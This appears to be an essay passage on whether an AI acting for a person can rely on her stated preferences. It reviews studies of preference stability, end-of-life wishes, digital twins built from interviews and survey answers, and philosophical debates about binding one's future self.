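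The machine's advantage is (2p − 1)(1 − p), where p is the chance that she gives her usual answer. It is largest when p is 0.75, where the machine matches her 75% of the time and she matches herself 62.5% of the time. It disappears if she always gives her usual answer, and also if she is equally likely to give either answer, because then she has no usual answer for the machine to copy.

So a machine can score higher than retest agreement, which researchers often use as a benchmark for digital twins. The formula also helps interpret the kidney results. Someone who departs from her usual answer 20% of the time will disagree with herself on two askings 32% of the time, since 1 − (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.32. For 6%, the figure is about 11%. The 6–20% in that study is therefore a different measure from retest disagreement and gives a smaller number.

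The figure of 89% assumes, among other things, that p is the same for every question. Suppose Ana always gives the same answer to 60% of the questions and tosses a coin for the rest. Her agreement is still 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80%, but a machine that knows everything about her also gets 80%. For an average agreement of 80%, the best possible score is therefore between 80% and 89%, depending on how her slips are spread across the questions.

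The formula also assumes that her answers are independent. If she remembers what she said on Monday and repeats it on Thursday to seem consistent, she will look steadier than she is. The machine also has to know her usual answer. Researchers can learn this for a kidney case by asking ten times, but Ana will decide about the house only once.

The most important assumption is that Ana's usual answers stay the same. Suppose she never slips, but each month she changes her mind about one question in five, chosen at random. After one month, 80% of her answers match her original ones, just as they did with slips. After two months, the match is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, where 0.2 × 0.2 is the share of questions on which she has changed her mind twice and returned to her original answer.

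| Why Ana's answers differ | Agreement after one month | Agreement after two months | Score after two months of a machine with her original usual answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random slips | 80% | 80% | 89% |
| Lasting changes of mind | 80% | 68% | 68% |

Two answers can't distinguish between a person who only slips and one whose preferences are really changing, but three can. If she only slips, her first and third answers agree as often as her first and second. If her preferences are changing, they agree less. The falling agreement between sessions in the kidney study is weak evidence of real change. Such evidence would show only that a change lasted, not whether it came from better thinking or from boredom.

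### Patients' wishes over months and years

The kidney study covered little more than a week. Doctors need to know whether preferences stay stable for longer, because an advance directive is useful only if patients still want what they wrote down.

Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues (2014), in *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences*, reviewed studies that had asked people more than once about treatment near the end of life. They could calculate stability for 24 studies, and in 17 of them more than 70% of preferences stayed the same. Preferences were generally steadier among hospital inpatients and seriously ill outpatients than among older adults without a serious illness. Refusals of treatment were also steadier than requests for it, so a doctor has somewhat better grounds for relying on an old refusal than on an old request. The reviewers could not calculate an overall figure because the studies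 differed too much in method and in the time between questions.

*Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) disputes the conclusion that most patients' wishes are stable. This newer review covered 25 later studies with 5,711 patients. In 10 of the studies, at least half of the patients changed a goal or preference. Murali and colleagues argue that earlier reviews found stability because they relied on studies that asked patients only twice, a short time apart. They want doctors to prepare patients and families to decide when the time comes, instead of relying on documents.

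But they counted a patient as unstable after any change, and the more often researchers ask, the more patients will seem to change because of noise alone. If patients never really changed their minds but gave their usual answer 89% of the time, 20% would seem to have changed after being asked twice, 38% after being asked four times, and 57% after being asked seven times, the most in any of the studies.

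The review's analysis fits this explanation fairly well. Among the 15 better studies, each extra round of questions was associated with a rise of about 7 percentage points in the share of patients whose preferences changed, while the length of the follow-up made no measurable difference. Real drift should produce more change over longer periods. But Murali and colleagues call the analysis exploratory, and with only 15 studies it could easily have missed an effect of time.

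Some changes followed a pattern, so noise isn't the whole explanation either. In one study, patients who had recently been in hospital were more likely to switch to wanting to die at home. In another, patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to switch to wanting aggressive treatment. A machine following their informed preferences would try to correct a change based on such a misunderstanding rather than copy it. Other changes may be real but brief. Murali and colleagues mention a study in which terminally ill patients were asked about their will to live every 12 hours, and it rose and fell with their health and mood.

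All this evidence comes from a fairly narrow group of people. *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time*, another review, found that most of the research on older people involved white adults living at home in North America or Europe.

### A snack for next week

Some preferences change within hours, in ways anyone could predict. Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, offered free snacks to 200 employees in Amsterdam. The employees first chose a snack for the following week, either fruit or something like a chocolate bar or crisps. A week later the researchers came back and told them they could choose again.

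About half the employees chose fruit in advance. On the day, roughly 70% of these people switched to an unhealthy snack, while only about 5% of those who had planned an unhealthy snack switched to fruit. Random slips would have sent people in both directions, but nearly everyone who switched chose an unhealthy snack. The two choices agreed a little over 62% of the time, and applying the retest formula to that figure would wrongly suggest that each person had a usual answer and gave it three-quarters of the time.

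The same tastes can produce both choices. Read and van Leeuwen illustrate this with a healthy option that is worth 25 immediately and another 200 later, and an unhealthy one that is worth 100 immediately and another 100 later. Suppose a person counts later benefits at half their value. When she chooses what to eat now, the healthy option is worth 25 + 100 = 125 to her and the unhealthy one 100 + 50 = 150. When she chooses a week ahead, all the benefits come later, so the healthy option is worth 225 / 2 = 112.5 and the unhealthy one 200 / 2 = 100. Her ranking reverses even though she discounts later benefits by the same amount both times.

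A machine could learn this pattern and predict both answers correctly, but it would still have to decide whether to order the fruit or the chocolate. Better prediction won't settle which preference it should follow.

The employees probably knew what they would want. Some were hungry when they chose in advance and would be hungry again when the snack came, so they could judge what they would want by what they wanted at that moment. Even they chose more healthily for next week than for now. Read and van Leeuwen compare them to smokers who promise to quit after a last cigarette. People in this position know their future tastes but ask more self-control of their future selves than they will accept today.

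Current hunger did cause a mistake. The researchers varied whether people chose just after lunch or late in the afternoon, and told them what time of day the snack would arrive:

| When the snack would arrive | Chose an unhealthy snack if hungry now | Chose an unhealthy snack if full now |
|---|---|---|
| Late afternoon, when hungry | 78% | 56% |
| After lunch, when full | 44% | 26% |

People took their future hunger into account, as the difference between the rows shows. But the difference between the columns shows that they also let their present hunger affect the choice, even though it would be irrelevant on the day they were choosing for. Ana could make the same mistake in her notes. If she wrote them the morning after her neighbours' party had kept her awake, she might say more about peace and quiet than she would want the machine to act on three weeks later.

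Snack choices may exaggerate how unstable preferences are, since people can switch from an apple to a chocolate bar without giving up much. In field experiments on workplace and university lunches, *Advance Ordering for Healthier Eating?* found that people who ordered ahead chose meals with about 5% to 10% fewer calories, though the smaller reduction was only marginally significant.

### Forecasting your own tastes ten years ahead

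Ana could perhaps warn the machine that her tastes will change, but *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) suggests that she would underestimate how much. The researchers recruited most of their more than 19,000 participants, who were aged 18 to 68, through the website of a French television programme. Some predicted how much they would change in the next ten years, and others reported how much they had changed in the last ten. The researchers then compared people's predictions with the memories of people ten years older. For example, they compared 30-year-olds' predictions with 40-year-olds' memories of the same decade of life.

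At every age, people predicted less change than the older group remembered. This was true of their personalities, basic values and best friends, and of their favourite music, food, holidays and hobbies. Older people predicted and remembered less change than younger people did, but the gap between prediction and memory remained.

In a smaller study of 170 people, one group said they would pay an average of $129 now to see their current favourite band in ten years' time. Others said they would pay only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years earlier perform in the coming week. Quoidbach and colleagues conclude that people pay too much for the chance to enjoy their present tastes later. That seems likely, though some of the difference could be because some of the older favourites were past their best.

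Psychologists and statisticians soon found weaknesses in these studies. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the studies relied on people's memories of who they used to be, and that measurements of actual change would have been more convincing. The predictions may have been right, and people may have remembered more change than had occurred.

To test whether people remembered past changes accurately, Quoidbach and colleagues compared their results with a separate survey that had measured the personalities of 3,808 Americans twice, about ten years apart. The correlation in that survey was 0.52, where 1 would mean no change. In their own data, people's present personalities had a correlation of 0.51 with the ones they remembered and 0.65 with the ones they predicted. So people remembered about the right amount of change but predicted too little. The comparison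 involved different people and a different questionnaire, and it covered only personality. Nobody checked the remembered changes in music or food against a record made at the time.

The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised a different problem, which Berreby explained on the website Big Think. Suppose each of your five favourites has a 20% chance of changing in ten years. For each one, your best guess is that it will stay the same, so you answer "same" five times and the researchers record that you expect no change. On average, one of the five will have changed, so your answers look like an illusion even though they were sensible.

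This objection accounts for part of the result. The questionnaire originally had four possible answers, from "certainly the same" to "certainly different", and the researchers reduced them to two. With all four, which let people express some doubt, the effect was about a third as large but still statistically significant. Quoidbach and colleagues also asked 1,163 people how much they had changed, or would change, "as a person", and found the same gap. Ellenberg's argument doesn't apply to that question. People probably underestimate how much they will change, but by less than the study of favourites suggests.

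So Ana's confidence that she will always love the city is weak evidence that she will. The machine could allow for the error by assuming that she will change about as much as other people her age. But statistics about other people don't show in which direction she will change, so they could only make the machine's predictions of her preferences less certain.

### Which preferences last long enough?

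The answer depends on the kind of preference and how long the machine must rely on it. Over a few weeks, preferences look stable where most considerations favor the same choice. In the easiest kidney cases, people departed from their usual answer only about 6% of the time, and a machine can treat most of these departures as slips. During Ana's six weeks away, the machine can safely assume that she still wants her home insured and doesn't want to pay for a wet cellar.

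When two options are close, a person's preference between them is unstable even over a few days, and waiting for more data may not help if the person has no usual answer. Appetites can change within a day but still follow a pattern. Ana probably wants chocolate at much the same times each week, so the machine can copy that pattern even though any single answer would be out of date by the evening.

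Many patients keep to their decisions about treatment, especially refusals, over months and years, although illness and low mood can change those decisions. The evidence is weakest for ten years or more, the period that matters for a house. A correlation of 0.52 between two measurements of personality allows for a lot of change, and the studies of tastes over that period rely on people's memories. We can reasonably expect Ana to be recognisably the same person in ten years, but we can't assume she will rank the sea and the choir as she does now.

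The machine's own decision could also change Ana's ranking. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, point out that people often come to prefer something after they start doing it, so a system that changes what people do may also change what they like. None of the stability studies tested this, because nobody had to live with a machine's choices between rounds of questions. If the machine buys the house, Ana may come to prefer the evenings she spends by the sea, but if it declines and she goes on singing in the city, she may grow to love the choir more.

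## How well do current systems predict one person in a new situation?

Even if Ana's preferences stay the same for six weeks, the machine still has to predict what she would say about a house that isn't in her records. Researchers have tested this kind of prediction by building digital twins of real people. Some of the results sound impressive and others dismal, and much of the difference comes from how the researchers scored the predictions.

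### Building a digital twin

Unlike a P4, a twin usually involves no training. The researcher puts text about a person into a language model's instructions, adds a question with a list of permitted answers, and tells the model to answer as that person would. The model stays the same, so it can answer as Ana in one request and as her sister in the next.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) collected unusually rich data for this purpose in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. Each of 1,052 US adults spent about two hours talking to an AI interviewer. The interviewer followed an existing research script, which starts with the person's life story and goes on to family, work, health, money and politics, and added its own follow-up questions. The average participant spoke about 6,500 words. Participants then answered the General Social Survey (a long-running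 survey of Americans' circumstances and opinions), filled in a personality questionnaire, and played five short games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

In a 2026 revision of the study, the twins ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Some received only the interview, some only the person's other survey answers, and some both. The researchers withheld the answers each twin had to predict. They also dropped 27 survey questions that were nearly the same as questions in the interview script, which left 150. Even so, the interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten, and some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, if someone mentions being a full-time student, the model can infer that she probably has no supervisor at work.

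### Four ways to score the same twin

The simplest score is raw agreement, the share of questions on which the twin and the person give the same answer. Suppose researchers ask 100 people whether they would rather live near family or work, and 70 choose family. A twin that answers "family" for everybody agrees with 70% of them without using information about any of them.

Researchers often divide raw agreement by test-retest agreement so that a twin isn't penalized for missing answers that people don't repeat themselves. If these 100 people repeat their own answers 80% of the time, the twin that always says "family" scores 0.70 / 0.80 = 0.875, which makes it sound nearly as good as asking the person.

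Correlation across people measures, for one question at a time, how closely the differences among the twins' answers match the differences among the people's. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if the relationship is perfect. The twin that always says "family" gets no credit here, because its answer never varies. Suppose a better set of twins says "family" for 50 of the 70 people who said family, and "work" for 20 of the 30 who said work. These twins also agree with 70 people out of 100, but their correlation is about 0.36.

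Correlation across questions takes one person at a time, and checks whether the twin gives its higher answers where the person does. Here a useless twin can do very well. Suppose three people rate three features of a house out of ten:

| | Dry cellar | Garden | New kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Ben | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Carla | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Average | 9 | 6 | 3 |

A twin that gives everybody the average ratings can't distinguish Ana from Carla. Its ratings still have a correlation of at least 0.94 with those of each of the three people, because all three care most about the cellar and least about the kitchen.

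Which score matters depends on the decision. Nearly everyone wants their home insured, so a machine that gives the most common answer will renew Ana's insurance correctly without knowing anything about her. People differ much more about whether to leave a city for a small town, so the machine needs to know how Ana differs from other people to make that decision for her. Of the four scores, correlation across people measures this best, but it could be perfect even if every twin rated every house three points too low.

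### What two hours of interview add

On the survey questions, the twins built by Park and colleagues chose exactly the same answer as the person this often:

| What the prediction used | Same answer |
|---|---|
| The commonest answer to each question | 59.3% |
| A short self-description | 59.7% |
| Age, sex, race, party and ideology | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
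| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predictions based on demographic facts scored only about one point higher than guessing the most common answer. Using the interview and the survey together raised the score by 13.5 points over that baseline, about two-thirds of the way to how well people matched their own answers when retested.

The original version of the study became known for a different figure. In 2024, interview-based twins running on an older model, GPT-4o, matched people's answers 85% as often as people matched their own answers when asked again. On the revision's shorter list of questions, GPT-4o scores 83% on this measure. Opus 5.5 scores 88%, or 92% if the twin also has the survey answers. But a twin with only demographic facts scores 77%, and picking the most common answer to each question scores about 75%. So a twin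 could score 85% without capturing most of what is distinctive about a person.

Dividing by retest agreement also hides some of the progress since then. Given the interview, GPT-4o closed a little under a third of the gap between guessing the most common answer and retest agreement, and Opus 5.5 closed half. Retest agreement is a reasonable point of comparison, though the calculation about random slips showed that it isn't a strict upper limit.

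The twins had a small advantage in this comparison. Their survey data came from the same sitting as the answers they predicted, while the people had to repeat their own answers after two weeks. When the researchers scored the twins against the later answers instead, accuracy fell from 72.8% to 70.7%.

About a quarter of the survey's questions concern facts and behaviour rather than preferences, and the interviews were most useful for these. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, interview twins scored 0.46 on facts and behaviour but only about 0.28 on political attitudes and 0.27 on social and moral ones. Adding the survey answers raised both figures for attitudes to about 0.4, compared with roughly 0.6 for the people themselves. Ana's emails and bank records are probably also more useful for predicting facts and behaviour than attitudes, because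 they contain plenty about how she lives but less about what she thinks of possibilities that have never come up.

### Steady, and sometimes steadily wrong

Park and colleagues ran the twins of 200 participants a second time. Twins built from the interview and survey repeated 95% of their survey answers, while the people had repeated only 80% of theirs. If the twins had learned each person's usual answers, this consistency would have let them do better than the people's own retest. They did worse, so most of their errors weren't random. About 27% of the twins' answers were wrong and only about 5% changed on the second run, so at least 22% were wrong the first time and repeated on the second. Ana's machine couldn't find these mistakes by running its prediction twice.

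It might do better by estimating how likely each answer is. The researchers asked for these probabilities for 200 participants and found them well calibrated, which means that about 70% of the answers given a 70% chance were correct. The calculation about when to ask Ana used a probability like this. A twin that had only demographic facts was also well calibrated, but its probabilities were hardly more informative than the overall distribution of answers. The twins with interviews and survey answers more often correctly rated a particular answer as nearly certain.

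### Choices made for money

In the five games, people made choices instead of describing themselves. In one, each of four players received $4 and decided how much to put into a common pot, which the researchers doubled and divided equally. To compare the games, the researchers put every choice on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured the average distance between the twin's choice and the person's.

Twins given only demographic facts were off by 0.27 on average, and those also given the interview and survey were off by 0.29, a difference that could easily be chance. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. So two hours of interview and a long survey didn't measurably improve the predictions. When people played again two weeks later, their choices differed from their first ones by 0.21.

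The same twins score very differently on the other measures. Within each game, their correlation across people averaged 0.11, compared with 0.44 for people's own retest. Calculated across the five games for each person, the correlation was 0.45, mainly because a twin scores higher on that measure if it predicts which games lead people to part with more money. A model fine-tuned on other participants' data achieved the smallest error, 0.24, by giving nearly everyone the same answer.

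Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal how people see themselves and what they say they value, but not how they act on those values when money or reputation is involved. That would seriously limit a machine working from Ana's notes. But the choices in the games were hard to predict partly because the players' preferences were less settled. Among the 200 people in the comparison above, only 53% of those choices were the same both times.

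### Nineteen new studies

The most discouraging results come from *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025). The study used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset in which more than 2,000 Americans each answered over 500 questions on subjects including personality, abilities and economic preferences. An earlier test on this dataset reported that digital twins were 72% accurate, or 88% as accurate as people's own earlier answers to the same questions, but it didn't compare them with twins built from demographic facts alone.

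Peng and colleagues invited the same people back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 of them took part. The studies had 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share a particular article or how likely they were to apply for a particular job. Each person's twin answered the same questions, using everything that person had said in the original survey.

They measured accuracy by distance. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is wrong by one-sixth of the scale and scores 0.833. The averages were:

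| What the twin had | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Over 500 answers from the person | 0.748 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 |
| No model, only random answers | 0.629 |

The difference between using 500 answers and using 14 facts could easily be chance. A score of 0.748 is also unimpressive. If people's answers were spread evenly along a scale, a twin that always chose the midpoint would be wrong by a quarter of the scale on average, and would score 0.75.

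The correlation across people was about 0.20, which Peng and colleagues compare to the correlation between height and intelligence. The correlation was about 0.15 for twins given only demographic facts, so the personal data helped only slightly to distinguish one person from another. A machine choosing between the house and the flat on evidence this weak would rely mostly on what people in general would do.

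### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues also looked for patterns in the twins' errors and described five. Park and colleagues then checked their own twins for each.

Insufficient individuation means that the twins' answers stay too close to the generic answer the model would give about no one in particular, and vary too little from one twin to the next. In tests by Park and colleagues, twins given only demographic facts matched the generic answer 75% of the time and the actual person 61% of the time. Twins given the interview and survey matched the generic answer 64% of the time and the person 73% of the time.

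A twin stereotypes when it answers as a typical member of the person's group would. Critics of the P4 had a similar worry, that a model might give the most common opinion when a patient held an unusual one. When the twins with both kinds of data departed from the demographic prediction, they were right 64% of the time, while the demographic prediction was right only about a quarter of the time. This is some reassurance for people with unusual opinions, at least when the question comes from a survey like the one in the twin's data.

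Representation bias means that twins are more accurate for some groups than for others. When the twins had only demographic facts, the gap in accuracy between the best-predicted and worst-predicted levels of education was 6.9 percentage points. The richer data reduced it to 2.7. The twins were least accurate for people who hadn't finished high school and for those with very low household incomes. These people also changed their own answers most over two weeks, which may explain part of the lower accuracy.

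The fourth distortion, ideological bias, is a leaning that the twins share no matter whom they represent, such as a more favourable view of technology or of human nature. Park and colleagues found that the twins given the interview and survey had almost no lean towards either political side, but rated people as fairer and more helpful than the participants did. If Ana's machine had this bias, it might overestimate how much she would trust the seller.

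The last is hyper-rationality, where the twins answer as if they were better informed and more logical than the people they represent. Richer data did not reduce this in the games. But the name doesn't fit every error. In the trust game, a player could send up to $3 to another player, who received three times the amount sent and could return some of it. Second players returned 47% on average, so each dollar sent brought back about $1.41, and sending everything was most profitable. People sent 68%, while the twins sent only about half. The model also sent half when it had no information about anyone. At least in this game, the twins seem to have been following the model's default rather than reasoning more logically than people do.

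### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The figures of 72.8% and 0.748 are hardly comparable because they come from different measures. Random guessing scores 35% on the exact-match measure that Park and colleagues used, and 0.629 on the distance measure in the Columbia study.

Part of the gap between the 0.86 correlation that Park and colleagues report for personality and the Columbia figure of 0.20 comes from how the 0.86 was calculated. It is a correlation across five traits within each person, so a twin can score well by reproducing the general tendency of people to rate themselves as more conscientious than neurotic. Demographic facts alone are enough to reach 0.73. For twins built from interviews, the correlation is 0.83 when calculated within each person and 0.56 when calculated across people.

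Some disagreement remains after this correction. On survey questions with ordered answers, the twins with the interview and survey had a correlation across people of about 0.64, far above the Columbia study's 0.20. The estimation method allows for the small number of possible answers, which raises the figure somewhat. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the questions. These twins predicted answers to a survey after seeing the person's other answers to the same survey, and somebody's view on one kind of government spending is a good guide to their view on another. The Columbia twins faced tasks unlike most of what was in their data. When Park and colleagues tested their twins on choices unlike the twins' data, in the money games, the correlation across people was 0.11, even lower than in the Columbia study.

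The Columbia twins also ran on older models, but a newer model might not have helped them much. Replacing GPT-4o with Opus 5.5 raised survey accuracy from 68.3% to 72.8% for twins with full data, and from 56.2% to 60.4% for twins with only demographic facts. Full data therefore still added about 12 points. The newer model seems better at predicting people in general, but only a little better at using what makes one person different.

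Park and two of his colleagues on the interview study later founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people. They had designed the study and collected the data before that, but revised it afterwards. They haven't released the interviews, which would be hard to anonymise, whereas the Columbia data are public. The commercial interest and the unreleased interviews are a reason to want other groups to repeat the study, though its poor results on the games suggest that the researchers weren't hiding failures.

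For Ana, the Columbia study and the games are the better guide. The machine could probably guess her views on most everyday matters from her views on similar ones, but nothing in her records resembles the offer of a house in an unknown town.

### When the situation changes

The letter about her sister's job also makes the offer difficult. Ana had a clear view about living far from her sister, and the machine has to predict whether this news would change it. *HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tested this ability directly.

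Researchers asked 54 people about healthcare, surveillance cameras and zoning, the rules about what may be built where. A chatbot interviewed each person about their reasons, and language models then read the interviews. The models had to infer each person's current beliefs, such as whether more reliable technology would make them more or less favourable to cameras, and predict how they would respond to a new situation. In one question, participants rated their opinion of surveillance from 1 to 10, supposing that the authorities kept camera footage for only two days and checked it only after problems. They also rated how much reasons such as privacy mattered to them, from 1 to 5.

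The scoring for new situations was generous. On the ten-point scale, a prediction counted as correct if it was within two points of the person's answer, so a prediction of 6 was correct if the person answered anything from 4 to 8. On the five-point scale, it had to be within one point.

The best results can be compared with the earlier ones by calculating how much of the gap between the commonest answer and the retest each twin closed:

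| Test | Commonest answer | Twin | Retest | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers (Park and colleagues) | 59.3% | 72.8% | 79.5% | 67% |
| Current beliefs (Li and colleagues) | 65.8% | 77.6% | 84.8% | 62% |
| New situations (Li and colleagues) | 58.2% | 68.6% | 85.7% | 38% |

The twins fell much further short of the people's own consistency when the situation changed. The retest figures for the last two rows come from only 13 people, so the percentages in the final column are rough. The generous scoring also favours predicting the most common answer, which was often within range but far off when it missed. That prediction had an average error of 2.54 points on a five-point scale, compared with 1.18 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most accurate model in new situations.

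The models' main weakness was in predicting whether a person would change their mind. On healthcare, GPT-4o got this right only 49% of the time, though it got the direction of a change right 89% of the time. Li and colleagues describe the models as averse to change because they tended to predict that a person's opinion would stay the same. A machine with this bias would read Ana's note about staying near her sister, read the letter, and still refuse the house.

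More data about the person didn't fix this. Using the whole interview instead of five answers seemed to help a little with predicting current beliefs, but it changed accuracy in new situations by less than one percentage point. On two of the three topics, it also made a model more confident in its wrong predictions. Park and colleagues found well-calibrated probabilities for ordinary survey questions, but that calibration may not hold in new situations. A machine might ask Ana at the right times about familiar matters, but be wrongly confident about an unfamiliar one and not ask.

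Data about the person's other opinions helped even less. GPT-4o predicted 40% of responses to new situations correctly with only demographic facts, 45% with the person's interview on a different topic, and 63% with their interview on the same topic. Li and colleagues conclude that the model was mostly matching the question to related remarks. It wasn't finding a general way of thinking in what someone said about cameras and applying it to zoning. The argument for learning Ana's values relied on the hope that models will find a few values behind many choices and apply them in new areas, and this result is evidence against that hope for today's models.

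Twins can overestimate change as well as underestimate it. Park and colleagues also ran five published experiments in which people read different versions of a situation. In one, a nursing home employee had switched patients' medicines, either on purpose or by accident, and the researchers counted how many people then chose a task that involved assigning blame. Both people and twins chose it more often when the switch was deliberate, but the twins with interviews and survey answers exaggerated the difference. Across the five experiments, the effects for these twins were typically about five times as large as those for people. More than a third of the exaggeration came from the twins' answers varying too little within each group, and the rest from real overreaction to the change. So an engineer can't correct twins' predictions just by making their answers more or less sensitive to the situation.

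### Fitting a model to choices

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, a small neural network fitted to 20 of a person's decisions predicted that person better than language models prompted with the same 20.

Park and colleagues found closer results when they trained decision trees, a standard statistical method that sorts people by a series of simple questions, to predict each survey answer from a person's other answers. The trees were right 72.6% of the time, almost exactly as often as the twins with the interview and survey. An openly available language model was right 75.2% of the time after the researchers fine-tuned it on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers. When they trained it on demographic facts alone, it reached only 62.2%, so the training worked mainly because the model also had rich data about each person.

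All these methods need examples of the kind of choice they will predict. For each question, the trees learned from about 840 other people's answers. With 200 people they were right 69.8% of the time, and with 50 only 60.9%, barely better than always guessing the most common answer. The kidney network needed 20 kidney decisions by the same person. Ana's machine could fit a model like this to her grocery choices, or to the short breaks she books every year. But she has never had an offer like the seller's, and no large group of other people has considered this house with her sister and her choir in mind. A language model can read the letter and the survey and take them into account, though the tests suggest it will often do so badly.

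### The choices nobody has tested

People in these studies had little at stake. Most of the questions were about opinions or imagined situations, and the games paid a bonus of at most $10. Park and colleagues waited two weeks between their two rounds of questions. None of the researchers built a twin and checked several years later whether it had correctly predicted decisions such as which house the person bought or which treatment they refused.

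It is hard to say whether twins would do better or worse on such decisions. People think longer about a house than about a survey question, so their choices might contain fewer random slips. But the choice would depend on news that nobody had when the twin was built, such as a sister's new job, and on tastes that might have changed since. The results so far suggest that twins would have trouble with both.

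Researchers could start such a test now by building twins for a few thousand volunteers, storing the data and the model, and recording what each person later decides about moving, changing jobs or having an operation. They could then describe each decision to the twin as the person faced it, including any new facts, and compare the twin's answer with the person's decision. The model would have to be trained before the decisions were made, so that it couldn't have read about them.

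Overall accuracy could also be misleading for decisions like Ana's. If somebody looked at 40 homes and took one, a twin that always declined would be right 97.5% of the time but would never find the person a home. Researchers would need to report separately how often the twin recognised the offers that people accepted.

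## Whose preferences count when the person changes?

Even if researchers ran such tests for decades and eventually built a machine that could predict Ana's every choice for the rest of her life, its predictions wouldn't determine what it should do when she wants opposite things at different ages. Suppose she buys the house by the sea and leaves the machine in charge of her affairs. At 50 she wants to sign a covenant, a binding legal promise that nobody will ever build on the field behind the house. Nobody can cancel the covenant once it is signed. At 70 she will want to sell the field to a builder and move back to the city. The machine predicts all this when she is 50, and it must decide whether to sign for her.

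More facts wouldn't settle the matter, because Ana could know at 50 exactly how she will feel at 70 and still want to protect the field. Her informed preferences at the two ages would then conflict too. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* calls this genuine value change.

Some conflicts between what a person wants now and what they will want later are easy to resolve. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) imagines Erik, whose pension scheme offers him a trip to a white-knuckle theme park when he is 90 if he pays an extra £50 this month. He would love the trip now but probably won't at 90, so he should keep his money. Fernando has a harder choice. His scheme will give 10% of his pension to effective charities if he makes a binding commitment today. He wants to do this but knows that once he retires he will prefer to leave the money to his children.

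The cases seem different because only the 90-year-old Erik will be on the ride, so his tastes are the ones that matter. Fernando's present wish is about the good his money will do for others and doesn't depend on what he will enjoy later. Ana's covenant is more like Fernando's pledge.

### The nobleman's promise

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known example of such a pledge in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In the version retold in *Parfit and the Russians* (Beck, 1989), a young Russian in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and wants to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks. "If I lose these ideals," he tells her, "I want you to think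 that I cease to exist." In middle age he does ask, and she refuses.

Parfit thinks the wife has understood something about what a person is. On his view, someone remains the same person over time through a chain of psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and character traits, which can be stronger or weaker. When few of them link a man to his younger self, we can speak of an earlier and a later self, much as we would speak of two people. The wife made her promise to the young socialist, who no longer exists, and only he could release her from it.

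Beck replies that the same theory undermines the gift. If a promise binds only the self who makes it, the young man can give away his own land, but not land that will belong to a later self. The wife has also had twenty years to change, so she may no longer be the self who promised. Her husband is no longer a socialist, but he still has some of his memories, habits and projects, so he should keep some of his right to release her from the promise.

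The point about the land is the most damaging. The more the older man resembles a stranger, the more reason the wife has to ignore his request, but the less right the young man has to decide what happens to the older man's land. If they are the same person, it is hard to see why he may not change his mind.

We probably also sympathize with the young man partly because of his ideals. Suppose he had been a miser who foresaw that he would become generous, and had made his wife promise to block any gifts. Few people would want her to keep that promise. So the example doesn't show that earlier preferences in general deserve protection from later ones.

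Unlike the wife, a machine in her position could keep the promise for fifty years without changing. That would remove Beck's worry about whether the wife is still bound, but also the chance that she would come to see her husband's side.

### Margo's earlier refusal

In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a patient in her fifties with Alzheimer's disease. A medical student who visited her reported that she painted the same simple shapes every day, enjoyed peanut butter and jelly sandwiches, and turned the pages of mystery novels without following the plot. He thought she was one of the happiest people he had ever known. Dworkin asks us to suppose that years earlier, while fully competent, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's. If she now catches pneumonia, should her doctors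 treat her?

Dworkin argues that they should follow the document. He thinks the point of autonomy is to let people shape their lives according to their own character and convictions. He rejects the view that we let people make their own decisions only because they usually know what is good for them, since we also let them make choices that we think are bad for them. On that view, an old document would count for little, because Margo could hardly have known how content she would be. Shaping one's life requires the ability to see it as a whole, which Margo has lost. Her signed refusal is therefore the last decision she made with the authority that autonomy gives.

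Dworkin makes a separate argument about Margo's welfare. He says people have experiential interests, in things they enjoy, such as Margo's sandwiches. They also have critical interests, in things they think make a life good or bad as a whole, such as raising children well or staying independent to the end. A critical interest can survive when the person stops thinking about it, just as a father still has an interest in his children's success while he is unconscious. Dworkin concludes that if Margo thought years of dementia would spoil the life she had made, keeping her alive harms her even though she enjoys each day.

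The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser answered Dworkin in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995). She doubts that most people care as much as he supposes about the overall shape of their lives, since many simply take each day as it comes. She also points out that people may know little when they sign such documents. A doctor has to explain an operation beforehand, but nobody has to explain dementia to a healthy person who fills in a form, and by the time she learns what it is like, she can no longer revise what she wrote. Dresser adds that, if Parfit is right about persons, Margo may have too few connections to the woman who signed the document to be bound by that woman's wishes. Dresser thinks Margo's carers should look to the interests of the contented patient, since she is the one who would die of the pneumonia.

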